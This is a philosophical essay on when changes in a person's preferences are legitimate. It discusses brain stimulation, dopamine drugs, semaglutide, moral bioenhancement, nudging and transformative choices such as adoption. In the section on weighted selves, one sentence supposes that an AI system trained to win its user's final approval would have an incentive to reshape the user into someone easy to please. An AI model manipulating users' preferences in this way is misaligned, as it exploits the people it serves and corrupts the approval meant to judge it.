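Mr. B., a psychiatric patient in Amsterdam, had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He dreaded uncertainty and anything illogical, kept seeking reassurance, and hoarded. Drugs and therapy had not helped enough. He signed a consent form for deep brain stimulation, in which a battery-powered device under the skin sends electrical pulses to electrodes in the brain. In December 2006, when he was about 60, surgeons implanted the device, targeting the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps process reward. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) report in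 *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* that his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild within six months, with cognitive behavioural therapy added. He felt calm and confident and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

Around that time he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He had never cared much about music, and for decades he had liked the same Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. Now he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without getting tired of them. He paced the room as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film.

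When the batteries ran down or the device was accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again. Mantione and colleagues take this as a sign that the stimulation directly caused the new taste. This is good evidence for a single case, though the interruptions were accidental and not part of a blinded test. The researchers also consider a less direct explanation, that the treatment made him confident and Cash's songs suited that confidence. If so, the stimulation gave him a new start, and he then found new music much as people do after a divorce or a new job.

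They deny that he swapped one compulsion for another. He enjoys the songs, feels no anxiety before playing them, and is not distressed when something stops him.

Mr. B. can explain why he loves Johnny Cash. He likes the low, raw voice and the fast rhythm, and he finds a song for every emotion. Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz, could say similar things. Mr. B. is describing real features of the music, but whether they matter to him depends on an electric current. When the battery is flat, they stop mattering to him even though the music is the same. His change therefore fails the test of responsiveness to reasons, at least at the step where the songs first began to move him.

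He seems to have had a new preference rather than just a long mood, since it lasted for years and led him to fill his shelves. It faded when its cause did, as moods do, but many people are patient only as long as they take their thyroid pills, and we still call them patient.

### Gambling on dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Dopamine agonists, which are drugs that mimic dopamine, relieve stiffness and slowness, but some patients who take them begin to gamble compulsively.

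Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found a gambling problem in 5.0 per cent. Of the patients on a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, gives a similar figure for gambling, 4.2 per cent. Respondents taking an agonist reported every such behaviour more often than those who had never taken one, and most of the behaviours more often than those who had stopped.

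For comparison, *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, a review, puts the lifetime rate of pathological gambling in the general public at roughly 0.9 to 2.5 per cent. Comparing patients with one another is more informative, because the disease itself might affect gambling. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, so some of the difference could be due to which patients get an agonist. Younger patients are at higher risk, for example, although Weintraub and colleagues still found the association after adjusting for age.

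According to the same review, doctors generally describe people with Parkinson's as industrious, punctual and cautious. A passion for slot machines is very different from such a person's earlier values. But a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse raises the risk, so the drug's effect depends partly on who takes it.

The gambler's and Mr. B.'s preferences both changed because something acted on the brain's reward system. If only the process mattered, we would have to judge the two changes alike. Yet most people would see no problem with Mr. B. continuing to enjoy his records, but would advise the gambler to contact his neurologist.

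A process theorist can reply that Mr. B. doesn't mind being interrupted, whereas a compulsive gambler can't stop. That is a fair reply for many patients, but the prevalence figures count behaviour and don't distinguish patients who came to love gambling from those who hate it. Someone who hates it has lost control of himself without changing his values. A patient who enjoys the casino and could walk away, but is spending his pension there, tests the process account because he differs from Mr. B. mainly in how much his new pastime costs him.

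Nobody intended the drug to make the patient gamble. Philosophers sometimes replace the manipulator in a thought experiment with a natural force, to test whether the victim's lack of responsibility depends on someone having manipulated them. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes Natalie, a gentle woman whose values change overnight because of an electromagnetic storm over her house. The drug is about as close to that storm as real life gets. A doctor who knew about the risk and didn't mention it has wronged the patient, but the patient's new wish to gamble is the same whether or not he was warned. So whether anyone should help him cash in his savings can't depend entirely on what the doctor said.

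### Which state to ask

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in a different region, the subthalamic nucleus. After three years he became manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer leave his bed, and they found no setting in between.

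The patient could live in a nursing home, where he would be bedridden but sane, or on a psychiatric ward, where he would be able to move around but manic. His doctors asked him to choose while he was not receiving stimulation, when they considered him competent. He chose the psychiatric ward, and was admitted to a chronic ward under a legal commitment.

If the doctors had asked him during the mania, he might well have given the same answer, but it would have counted for much less, because mania had damaged his judgement, including about whether his delusions of grandeur should continue. They asked him off stimulation, so he made the decision when he wasn't manic. Doctors treating anorexia can rarely do this because they can't temporarily switch the illness off.

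Turning the stimulator down restored the man's capacity to decide, but it also put him in a condition likely to favour one of the answers. He was lying helpless in bed when he answered, so he was painfully aware of what one of his two futures would be like and could only remember the other. In *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, Meier and D'Sa (2025) distinguish between the effect a treatment such as brain stimulation can have on a patient's capacity to decide and its effect on which option he chooses.

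Meier and D'Sa argue for using the reversibility of stimulation to obtain more authentic treatment preferences. In this case, one could treat what the man says when manic as useful evidence about what that life is like for him, including whether he is frightened or enjoying himself. But the decision should be the one he makes when he can weigh both lives.

In making this decision, he also agreed that others should sometimes ignore his wishes. If he demands during the mania to leave the ward and start a business empire, the staff can refuse, because he chose, while competent, an arrangement that would protect him from such plans. But if he begs them to turn the stimulator down, I think most people would agree that they should, because he could then reconsider with his judgement intact.

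In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a later article that retells the case, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue that a change in someone's values, roles and self-understanding is not in itself a problem, since widowhood and divorce also bring such changes. They think the important question is whether the patient experiences the change as disruptive or liberating. This test works well for Mr. B., who saw himself as a new and improved version of his old self. But mania can also feel liberating, so the test works badly for a manic patient, and anyone using it has to decide whether to ask him while he is manic or while he is not.

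### Semaglutide and the wish to drink less

Semaglutide is a drug for diabetes and obesity that mimics GLP-1, a hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. Some patients who took it for their weight noticed they had also lost interest in alcohol, and researchers have begun to test whether the drug caused this.

In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The dose was 0.25 milligrams for four weeks and 0.5 for the next four, and could rise to 1 milligram at the end. Craving fell more in the semaglutide group, an effect they class as medium (standardised effect 0.39, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.73). The semaglutide group also drank less in a laboratory session with their favourite drink, although only 25 participants had complete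 data for that comparison. The semaglutide group had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but they drank on just as many days, and their average daily consumption did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The trial was small and short, the doses were low, and the participants' drinking problems were moderate.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied 108 people with obesity who wanted treatment for their drinking. The dose was much higher, 2.4 milligrams a week, and participants also had therapy, as NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* indicates. The proportion of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo, according to HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists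 May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026). Because the placebo group also improved considerably, at most 14.7 points of the reduction can be attributed to the drug. AJMC (2026) notes that the researchers collected no data after the trial ended, so nobody knows whether participants kept drinking less after the injections stopped.

In a trial of semaglutide tablets, participants had fewer heavy drinking days, according to CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026). But the trial missed its main target, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, and the drug did not eliminate craving in the laboratory. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders*, a review of trial registrations, lists the planned main outcome as craving in response to alcohol cues.

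These details affect what kind of change the drug produces. The editorial *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* leaves open whether semaglutide works through the brain's reward system, through weight loss or by making drinking unpleasant. If a woman stops after two glasses because a third would make her queasy, she may like wine as much as ever but want to avoid feeling sick. Her preference for stopping is then derived. If wine no longer appeals to her, a fundamental preference has changed. The lower craving scores point towards a fundamental change, but the laboratory result from the tablet trial does not.

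Suppose the injection does change what she wants, and that she asked her doctor for this change. She has thought about her liver, her job and her children, and she has good reasons to drink less. Those reasons don't reduce her craving, but the injection may, and they explain why she is taking it. Like Elster's violinist, she is practising character planning, but with a drug. The drug changes her preference without any reasoning, but nobody has imposed the change on her.

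By contrast, the participants in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues agreed to take the drug without having set out to change their drinking, since the researchers excluded anyone who was seeking treatment or trying to cut down. Patients who take it for diabetes or obesity may not be thinking about alcohol at all. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. People who start a weight-loss drug often change other habits too, so the drug may not account for all of the reduction. But some of them have probably lost a taste they never asked to lose. Most will be pleased, though some, such as people who work with wine, might not be.

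Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert observe that people can reduce or stop a medicine whenever they like, while someone with a brain stimulator depends largely on a doctor to change its settings. The freedom to stop lets a patient renew or withdraw her consent with each dose, but it matters less if the drug has also changed her wish to stop. A man who has come to love roulette while taking a dopamine agonist may resist a lower dose because he would miss the casino and because he needs the drug to walk.

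### Unreasoned, hidden and unconsented

People may call a process of preference change bad for any of three reasons. A change is *unreasoned* if it did not result from considerations the person could weigh. It is *hidden* if the person does not know about the influence while it is working. It is *unconsented* if the person did not agree to have their preferences changed in this way, even if they agreed to the treatment that changed them.

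| Case | Unreasoned? | Hidden? | Unconsented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. B. comes to love Johnny Cash | Mostly | Nobody concealed it, but nobody foresaw it | Yes, though he agreed to the operation |
| A patient starts to gamble on a dopamine agonist | Yes | Yes, if he doesn't know the drug can do this | Yes, though he agreed to the drug |
| The Parkinson's patient first becomes manic | Yes | Perhaps, since mania reduces insight | Yes, though he agreed to the operation |
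| He chooses to return to mania | Yes | No | No |
| A drinker asks for semaglutide to reduce her craving | Yes | No | No |
| A volunteer takes semaglutide in a blinded trial | Yes | Yes, by agreement | No, if she knew it might reduce her drinking |
| A diabetic patient loses her taste for wine | Yes | Yes, if she doesn't know the drug can do this | Yes, though she agreed to the drug |

The volunteer in the blinded trial consents to secrecy, since she agrees not to be told whether her syringe contains semaglutide or a placebo. Influence can also work through good reasoning even when it is secret or lacks consent. A friend who secretly arranges for you to sit next to an eloquent vegetarian has hidden his influence, but you can still weigh the vegetarian's arguments. A prison that makes inmates attend excellent lectures on ethics gives them reasons openly but without their consent.

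Being unreasoned is by itself the least serious of the three faults. People drink coffee to feel keener on their work and take up exercise to feel less gloomy, and nobody thinks they have wronged themselves. Changing someone's preferences without their consent is more serious, because people are entitled to some say over what others do to their minds. Doing so secretly adds to the wrong by taking away their chance to object. When the change is an accidental side effect, as it was for the wine merchant, the patient has lost something she did not agree to lose, but her doctor has wronged her only if he should have warned her.

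### The dispute over moral enhancement

Some philosophers want to use drugs or other biomedical technology to give people better motives. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humans evolved to care about small groups and the near future, but now have technology that could let a few people kill millions. They doubt that education alone will improve people fast enough, so they call for research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, to be used alongside education.

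John Harris objects in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong. He cites *Paradise Lost*, where God makes human beings able to stand "though free to fall". If a treatment made it impossible to choose badly, Harris thinks, there would be no merit in choosing well. He has more faith in improving people's reasoning, and he points out that adjusting emotions is a crude method. The aggression that makes one man start a fight may help another defend a stranger.

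Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. A decent woman may be unable to bring herself to hurt a child, and nobody pities her for it. If a drug gave other people her motives, they would be as free as she is. This argument is convincing about how free people are after the change, but it doesn't address how the change came about, and two people can be equally free now even if one of them had no say in becoming who she is.

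Persson and Savulescu also test how much freedom is worth by imagining the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's brain. Whenever someone forms an intention to commit murder, the machine changes that person's mind without their noticing. Persson and Savulescu accept that the person loses some freedom, but argue that preventing the murder can matter more. Even a strict process theorist might agree about murder, but a machine that intervened to prevent minor wrongs, such as rudeness, would be much harder to accept.

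Thomas Douglas defends a more modest proposal in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). He argues that a person may sometimes use biomedical means to weaken emotions that interfere with good motives, such as racial aversion or a tendency to violent rage. For example, a magistrate might feel disgust towards an ethnic group, know that the disgust is baseless, and find that it still affects his sentencing however often he argues with himself. Harris would prefer him to overcome it by reasoning. In his 2013 reply to Harris, Douglas maintains that changing an emotion directly can be a moral improvement, even though the treatment supplies no moral understanding. The magistrate already has that understanding, since he knows his disgust is baseless.

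In *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?* (2015), Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer compare direct methods, such as drugs and brain stimulation, with indirect ones, such as moral education. In their view, the difference matters only so far as it reflects whether the person takes an active part in the intervention or undergoes it passively. Passive interventions carry a greater risk of undermining the person's autonomy and disrupting their identity, but they can be acceptable with proper safeguards.

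Mr. B. had both passive and active treatment. The stimulation worked whatever he did, while the therapy for his avoidance needed his effort. Talk can also change a person passively, as when someone absorbs a slogan. The magistrate takes a passive treatment as part of an active attempt to become fairer, which seems enough to answer Harris's objection in the magistrate's case. The objection has much more force against a government that put the same drug in the water supply.

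### A kindness drug in the coffee

Suppose a drug made people kinder and had no other effects, though no such drug exists. Martin owns a block of flats, bullies his tenants and sneers at his daughter. His wife, Joan, secretly puts the drug in his coffee every morning. Within months he has repaired the boilers and apologised to his daughter. He sleeps better and has friends for the first time in years, but he doesn't know why he has changed.

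Joan's treatment has all three faults. It gave Martin no reasons, he doesn't know about it, and he never agreed to it. On the outcome account it is a success, since Martin, his daughter and the tenants are all better off. A process theorist can admit these benefits and still say that Joan wronged Martin. She could have argued with him, threatened to leave or asked him to try the drug.

In *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues that if a state is going to make moral enhancement compulsory, a covert programme would respect liberty and autonomy better than an open one. He assumes that compulsion is justified, but Joan can't assume that about a husband who is merely unpleasant. Secrecy also means that if kindness makes Martin an easy target for swindlers, he can't guard against it, because he doesn't know that anything has changed him.

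The case would be different if Martin beat his tenants. A court could then restrain him, and might offer him treatment as an alternative to prison. The offer would put pressure on him, but he would know what was happening and could challenge it. Secretly dosing him would be defensible only if someone were in serious danger and no open measure would work in time. Even then, it would be justified by the danger to the victim, and only for as long as that danger lasted.

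It is less clear whether the kinder Martin deserves credit. De Marco and Cyr discuss a similar case in which manipulators give Chuck, the killer, the values of a very kind woman, and he then does charitable deeds he would never have considered before. Some theorists would praise him because he can do the right thing for the right reasons. Many other people judge that he deserves no credit. Martin's tenant can accept the boiler repair without settling this question, because he owed it to her anyway.

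Joan should be more careful. If Martin, newly generous, offers her half the building, she has strong reason to refuse, because she caused the generosity she would profit from. His daughter could accept a smaller present with a clear conscience, at least if she knew nothing about the coffee. How far others should defer to Martin's new wishes seems to depend partly on what they did to produce them.

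### Undoing a change that the person now values

Joan begins to feel guilty. If Martin likes being kind, does she still have to undo what she did?

The answer is fairly simple while she is still dosing him every morning. She has to stop and tell him, because each cup of coffee is a new secret intervention and his contentment with yesterday's dose is not consent to today's. He may then decide to take the drug himself. It would still work without giving him reasons, but he would know about it and have consented to it.

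Here too, Martin's answer may depend on whether he is on the drug when he is asked. He will probably want to continue while he is taking it, partly because he now cares about his tenants, but he may be furious and refuse once it wears off. It seems right to ask him after it has worn off, because Joan did not influence the values he would then be using. He would still remember the friends and the good nights' sleep, so he would be better informed than he was before she started. If he refuses, his tenants will have to rely on housing law for protection.

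Now suppose that Joan had arranged a single operation with permanent effects, and that Martin finds out ten years later. He is angry with her, but he does not want to be the man he was. De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, describes a similar case in which the change is for the worse. A surgeon secretly makes Sadie, a generous woman, miserly. She still somewhat dislikes this way of producing desires, but she would not feel alienated from her miserliness even after reflecting on how she acquired it. De Marco argues that she is still not fully responsible for her miserly acts, even though she accepts the change, because the surgeon bypassed her control over her own mind.

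Changing Martin back against his will would mean operating on his mind without his consent, which is what Joan did wrong. It would also hurt the person it was supposed to compensate. His old values would return to a changed life, in which his friendships, and perhaps his marriage, depend on his being kind. So Joan's duty to restore him becomes a duty to offer restoration, if that is possible, and he may decline.

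This appears to reward thorough manipulators. A thief can't escape the duty to return a necklace by hypnotising its owner into not wanting it, so it is odd if Joan can escape her duty by making Martin like what she did. But restoring Martin's old character would require another assault on his mind, unlike returning the necklace. Joan also still owes him the truth, an apology and compensation, and he could reasonably report her to the police. It is unfair that she keeps the kinder husband she wanted, but taking him away from her would mean using Martin to punish her.

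The case of the gambler on a dopamine agonist is easier, even if he says he has never been happier, because his doctor can reverse the change without performing a procedure on him. She can decline to keep prescribing the same dose, explain why, and look for another way to treat his stiffness. Once the gambling has faded, she can ask him what he thinks of it.

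## Life-changing choices and the test of later approval

Doctors can turn down a brain stimulator and ask the patient what he thinks of his life with it on, but there is no similar way to suspend parenthood and ask a parent about it. Although parents who once had doubts often say they are glad they had children, this may not settle whether their preferences changed legitimately.

Helen is 35, has no children and slightly prefers not to have any. The government sends every childless person her age a letter with a date for an introductory evening at an adoption agency, which anyone can cancel with one click. Helen means to cancel but forgets, so she goes. She likes the people there, and two years later she is the mother of a four-year-old called Sam. She says the letter was the best thing that ever happened to her.

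### Nudges

The letter is a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option but leaves them free to pick another. Other nudges include reminders, warnings, calorie labels and default rules, which determine what happens to people who do nothing. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

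Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan would be a terrific idea but never gets round to it. The university starts enrolling everyone automatically and lets them opt out. Edna stays in and is very glad. The test is an outcome test because it judges the nudge by its result, but it also seems to respect Edna because she supplies the standard. Sunstein compares nudging to a GPS device, which helps a driver with the route but lets her choose the destination.

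Suppose the government wrote to Helen for her own good. If it wrote for the sake of children who need homes, it would need a different defence.

Sunstein sorts the cases into three groups. Some people, like Edna, already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them act on it. Others have trouble with self-control, like a smoker who wants to quit and finally does because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. A third group would be content with whatever the nudge led to. In Sunstein's example, Mary likes a cheap health plan when it is the default, but would like an expensive one if that were the default. He accepts that the test favors neither plan, though it still rules out a plan that Mary would dislike.

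Helen may belong with Mary, and she has rather more at stake.

### Why Helen approves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is parenthood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, illustrates the first part of the definition with durian, a fruit that some people love and others say smells of dead rats. You can't learn from a description what it tastes like or whether you will like it. Adopting a child probably also changes a person's values, which trying durian does not.

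This makes it hard to choose sensibly beforehand. Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013) argues that people who decide whether to have children by imagining what parenthood will be like for them are relying on a fantasy, because they cannot know the value of the outcomes they are comparing.

It is also a problem for the as-judged-by-themselves test, as Paul and Sunstein argued in 2019 and again in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025). They object that the test gives no single answer about transformative choices because people might be happy either way. If Helen had cancelled, she would have taken a job in Lisbon, and at 60 she might have been equally glad that nobody had talked her into having children.

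Even if Helen would have been miserable in Lisbon, her approval of the letter is suspect because it comes from her love for Sam, which the letter itself brought about. Pettigrew makes this point in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). He imagines a government nudging him into adopting a child when he is keen to stay child-free. He would approve afterwards, even with full information and plenty of time to reflect. He might also approve if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail, because the child would seem worth it. Yet Thaler and Sunstein present nudging as a way to help people reach their own ends, and this government would have given him new ones.

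A natural fix is to ask people whether they approve of the nudge both before and after it. Helen slightly preferred to stay childless before the letter, so the letter fails this test. But Pettigrew describes a type of case, also discussed by the philosopher Krister Bykvist, in which a nudge passes both times and still seems wrong.

Suppose Priya gets the same letter. She rates being a parent at 10 and being childless at 9, and if she stays childless she will always rate them that way. If she adopts, she will come to rate being a parent at 3 and being childless at 1. She prefers parenthood both before and after the change, so she approves of the nudge both times. But it takes her from a life she would have rated at 9 to one she rates at 3.

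Someone can avoid this conclusion by denying that the two Priyas' ratings are on the same scale, but then they can't say that either Priya is worse off than the other.

### Sugden and Sunstein on whose judgement counts

The economist Robert Sugden had already objected to the test for a different reason. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, the paper that began his exchange with Sunstein, he argues that *Nudge* switches between a broad and a much narrower reading of "as judged by themselves". The broad reading no longer works as a rejection of paternalism, while the narrower one makes it more plausible that people want to make the choices in question.

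The narrower reading is about self-control. If Helen had longed for a child for years and kept putting it off, the letter would have helped her do what she wanted. Sunstein thinks such problems are common. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that this is a very weak test, and that the question began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use devices to restrain themselves. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a button that let gamblers lock themselves out, and they used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week.

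The wider reading appeals to latent preferences, meaning what a person would choose if she knew everything relevant and made no psychological errors. Sugden doubts that people have such preferences. In one of Sunstein's examples, which Sugden discusses, a patient named Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasizes what he could lose by refusing it. He would have refused if the doctor had emphasized what he could lose by having it. Sunstein says Thomas will be happy with either decision. Sugden replies that if Thomas reads a website with the opposite emphasis shortly before the operation, he may wish he had chosen differently. Since Thomas's judgement about what is good for him depends on the context, no one can use it to decide which context to put him in.

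Sunstein answers that he and Thaler meant the test to limit what paternalists may do. The two openly accept a mild form of paternalism and never meant the test to clear them of that charge.

Sugden also notices that Sunstein calls people's own judgements the guide for policy, but then adds that the real guide is welfare and that those judgements are a good way to test it. If Helen's judgement is the standard, her gladness settles the question in favour of the letter, but if it is only evidence about her welfare, somebody else might have better evidence.

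Sugden holds that nudges change the context in which people choose, not their preferences. That is true of Helen's letter, which worked because she forgot to cancel. But raising Sam did change what she cares about, and she is unlikely to change her mind after reading a website. Her approval is much steadier than Thomas's. Steadiness alone doesn't prove much, though, since the brainwashed Beth was also steady in her devotion to philosophy.

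### Welfare measures and other people's reports

Sunstein thinks cases like Mary's require looking directly at welfare. Paul and Sunstein think this may also be possible for transformative choices, although they see serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared.

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) finds fault with all the main measures of welfare. Measures of happiness leave out things that people reasonably care about. Measures based on preferences take too little account of people's biases and of what nearly everyone needs for a good life, and lists of objective goods allow too little for differences between people. Parenthood illustrates the problem with measuring happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the novelist Zadie Smith, who writes that her child gives her not much pleasure but a strange mixture of terror, pain and delight that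 she has learned to call joy. If Helen rated how pleasant her day had been every evening, her ratings might decline and miss the joy altogether.

A preference-based measure again requires choosing between the old Helen's preferences and the new Helen's. A list of objective goods avoids that choice. It would count Helen's close relationship as a good and might also count the career she gave up as one, but it's hard to see how it could add them up.

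She could also ask people who have already adopted, but an example in Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes their answers look less useful. In it, you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. But they are vampires now, so their enthusiasm shows only that vampires like being vampires.

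Their enthusiasm is still some evidence, since you would want to know if half of them had begged you to stay human. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman makes the stronger claim that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that if the earlier experience was similar enough, parenthood was not transformative for that person. This reply protects Paul's definition, but it also means that parenthood may be transformative for fewer people than one would expect. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that some aspects of parenthood are familiar anyway. Helen, for example, already knows what it is like to be short of money and sleep, and can expect to have less of both as a parent.

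Sarah Moss raises a subtler difficulty about statistics. Suppose that half of all people who have given birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who gave birth without an epidural do. A woman who doesn't yet know whether she will have an epidural can't simply apply the figure of one half to herself. Helen has a similar problem. Most adoptive parents she could ask had set out to adopt and went through a great deal of paperwork because they wanted a child, whereas she would adopt because she forgot to click a button. She would learn more from people who adopted in the same half-accidental way, including those who regret it, and from people who cancelled.

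### Pettigrew's weighted selves

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes making such choices by taking a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. Crockett compares this to solving a social dilemma. The method can be applied to Helen's letter.

1. List the selves who have a stake in the choice. For Helen, these are her past self at 25, her present self when the letter arrives, and her future self at 45.
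2. Give each of them a utility function, which assigns a number to each life according to how much that self values it. The future self who has adopted and the one who hasn't are different people in this respect, so each rates the life she actually has.
3. Give each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
4. Multiply each number by its weight and add up the results for each option. The nudge is acceptable, on this test, only if it moves her towards the option with the higher total.

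As a formula, the value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = *w*(past) × U(past, *a*) + *w*(present) × U(present, *a*) + *w*(future) × U(future, *a*).

The ratings here are invented.

| | Adopting | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|
| **Past Helen** | 2 | 8 |
| **Present Helen** | 4 | 7 |
| **Future Helen, rating the life she has** | 9 | 6 |
| **Total with weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.3** | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| **Total with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7** | 7.3 | 6.4 |

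The letter moved Helen towards the worse option if her present self gets most of the weight, but towards the better one if her future self does. If her past self's weight stays at 0.1, the verdict changes when her future self's weight passes 0.55, even if Helen's happiness and everyone's conduct stay the same.

The method handles Priya's case well. If her present and future selves each get half the weight, adopting scores 6.5 and staying childless scores 9, so the nudge fails the test. It would pass only if her present self got more than six sevenths of the weight.

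It also allows for uncertainty. Suppose Helen has a one-in-five chance of hating parenthood and rating it at 1. The expected rating from her future self falls from 9 to 7.4, and with the future-heavy weights the total for adopting drops to 6.18, just below the 6.4 for staying childless. Paul would object that Helen doesn't know these numbers and can't work them out by imagining parenthood. She could estimate them from other parents' reports, but that approach has the difficulties already mentioned.

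### Who sets the weights?

A government that wanted more adoptions could defend its letter by declaring that future selves deserve a weight of 0.7. It would then be relying on its own view of how Helen should live, which the "as judged by themselves" test was supposed to prevent.

If Helen sets the weights, she has to do it at a particular time. Before the letter, she might favour her present self. At 45, she might think that her earlier self, who nearly missed out on Sam, deserves hardly any weight. So the dispute between her old and new preferences becomes a dispute about the weights.

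Pettigrew makes the less arbitrary suggestion that the weights should reflect how closely connected the selves are. A future Helen who shares most of her present values would get more weight than one who shares few. The approval of people whom an experience has greatly changed would then count for less, which is sensible when there is a risk of manipulation. But it would also count for less when nobody manipulated them and the experience did them a lot of good, as with a man who leaves a violent gang and is horrified by what he used to value.

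An influencer can also abuse the future self's rating by changing it. A hypnotist might offer to make Helen perfectly content to sit in a bare room. Past and present Helen both rate this at 0, but the contented Helen would rate it at 10. With the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it scores 7.0, which beats the 6.4 for staying childless. The hypnotist would raise the total by making Helen easy to please, and an AI system trained to win its user's final approval would have an incentive to do the same.

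Connectedness offers some protection, because the woman in the bare room has almost nothing in common with Helen and so should get little weight. A patient hypnotist could avoid this protection by making a hundred small changes and checking the total before each one. Each new Helen would be closely connected to the last, as Ruth was during her course of pills. Comparing the final Helen with the original would reveal the manipulation, but the same test would also count against someone who had changed just as much over forty ordinary years.

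Another remedy is to ignore the approval of any self whom the influencer created. This excludes the approval a hypnotist produces, but a strict version would also exclude Helen's, since she wouldn't love Sam without the letter. To treat the two cases differently, Pettigrew's method must be combined with a process account that explains why it is wrong to influence someone by hypnosis but not by such a letter.

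### Callard's aspirants

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) offers such an account, or at least part of one. Callard examines how someone can have reasons to acquire a value she doesn't yet have. In one example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although so far it mostly puts her to sleep. She may promise herself chocolate for getting through a symphony, using something she already wants to help her become someone who loves the music. She knows that she grasps the music's value only in part, and she is trying to grasp it more fully.

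Finley lacked this proleptic reason when the jazz videos began. On Callard's account, a person doesn't have to move from one set of values to another in a single decision, so she doesn't need to compare two lives by a standard she doesn't yet understand.

Helen could have been an aspirant. Suppose she has spent Saturdays with her niece for a year. She finds them tiring, but keeps feeling that there is something in them she is only beginning to see. She starts reading about adoption and offers to look after her niece for a whole week. If the letter reaches her then, it speeds up something she was already doing. Her approval at 45 also means more, because at 35 she expected, with some reason, that her later self would be the better judge.

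The Helen who forgot to cancel had no such inkling when the letter arrived. But in the two years before Sam arrived, she could have become an aspirant by meeting children and trying to understand what other parents saw in parenthood. An agency that made her wait, sent her on a course and let her withdraw at any stage would have given her plenty of opportunity to do this. A nudge seems able to start an aspiration without spoiling it, provided that people then have ways to learn about what they are taking on and time to stop.

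The account is less helpful with sudden changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Saul, who in the New Testament persecutes Christians until he converts on the road to Damascus and becomes the Apostle Paul. He had no partial grasp of Christian values that he was trying to improve. Someone who never aspired to be a parent can become a devoted one after an unplanned pregnancy, and Owen was not working towards a life without climbing when he fell. If aspiration were necessary for legitimacy, none of these changes would be legitimate.

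Some of these people work on their new values only after the change. Holt had a child under social pressure and only then began to pay attention to what was good about being a parent, and a convert may spend decades trying to understand what happened to him one afternoon. Requiring aspiration either before or after the change would accommodate them, but a brainwasher's victim could also meet that requirement by working hard to deepen her appreciation of whatever he implanted. The requirement would also exclude a woman who falls in love over a hundred cups of coffee and never works on her values, though hardly anyone would object to the result. It is better to treat aspiration as one good route to new values among several. Callard set out to explain how people can rationally seek new values, which is a narrower task than saying which changes are legitimate.

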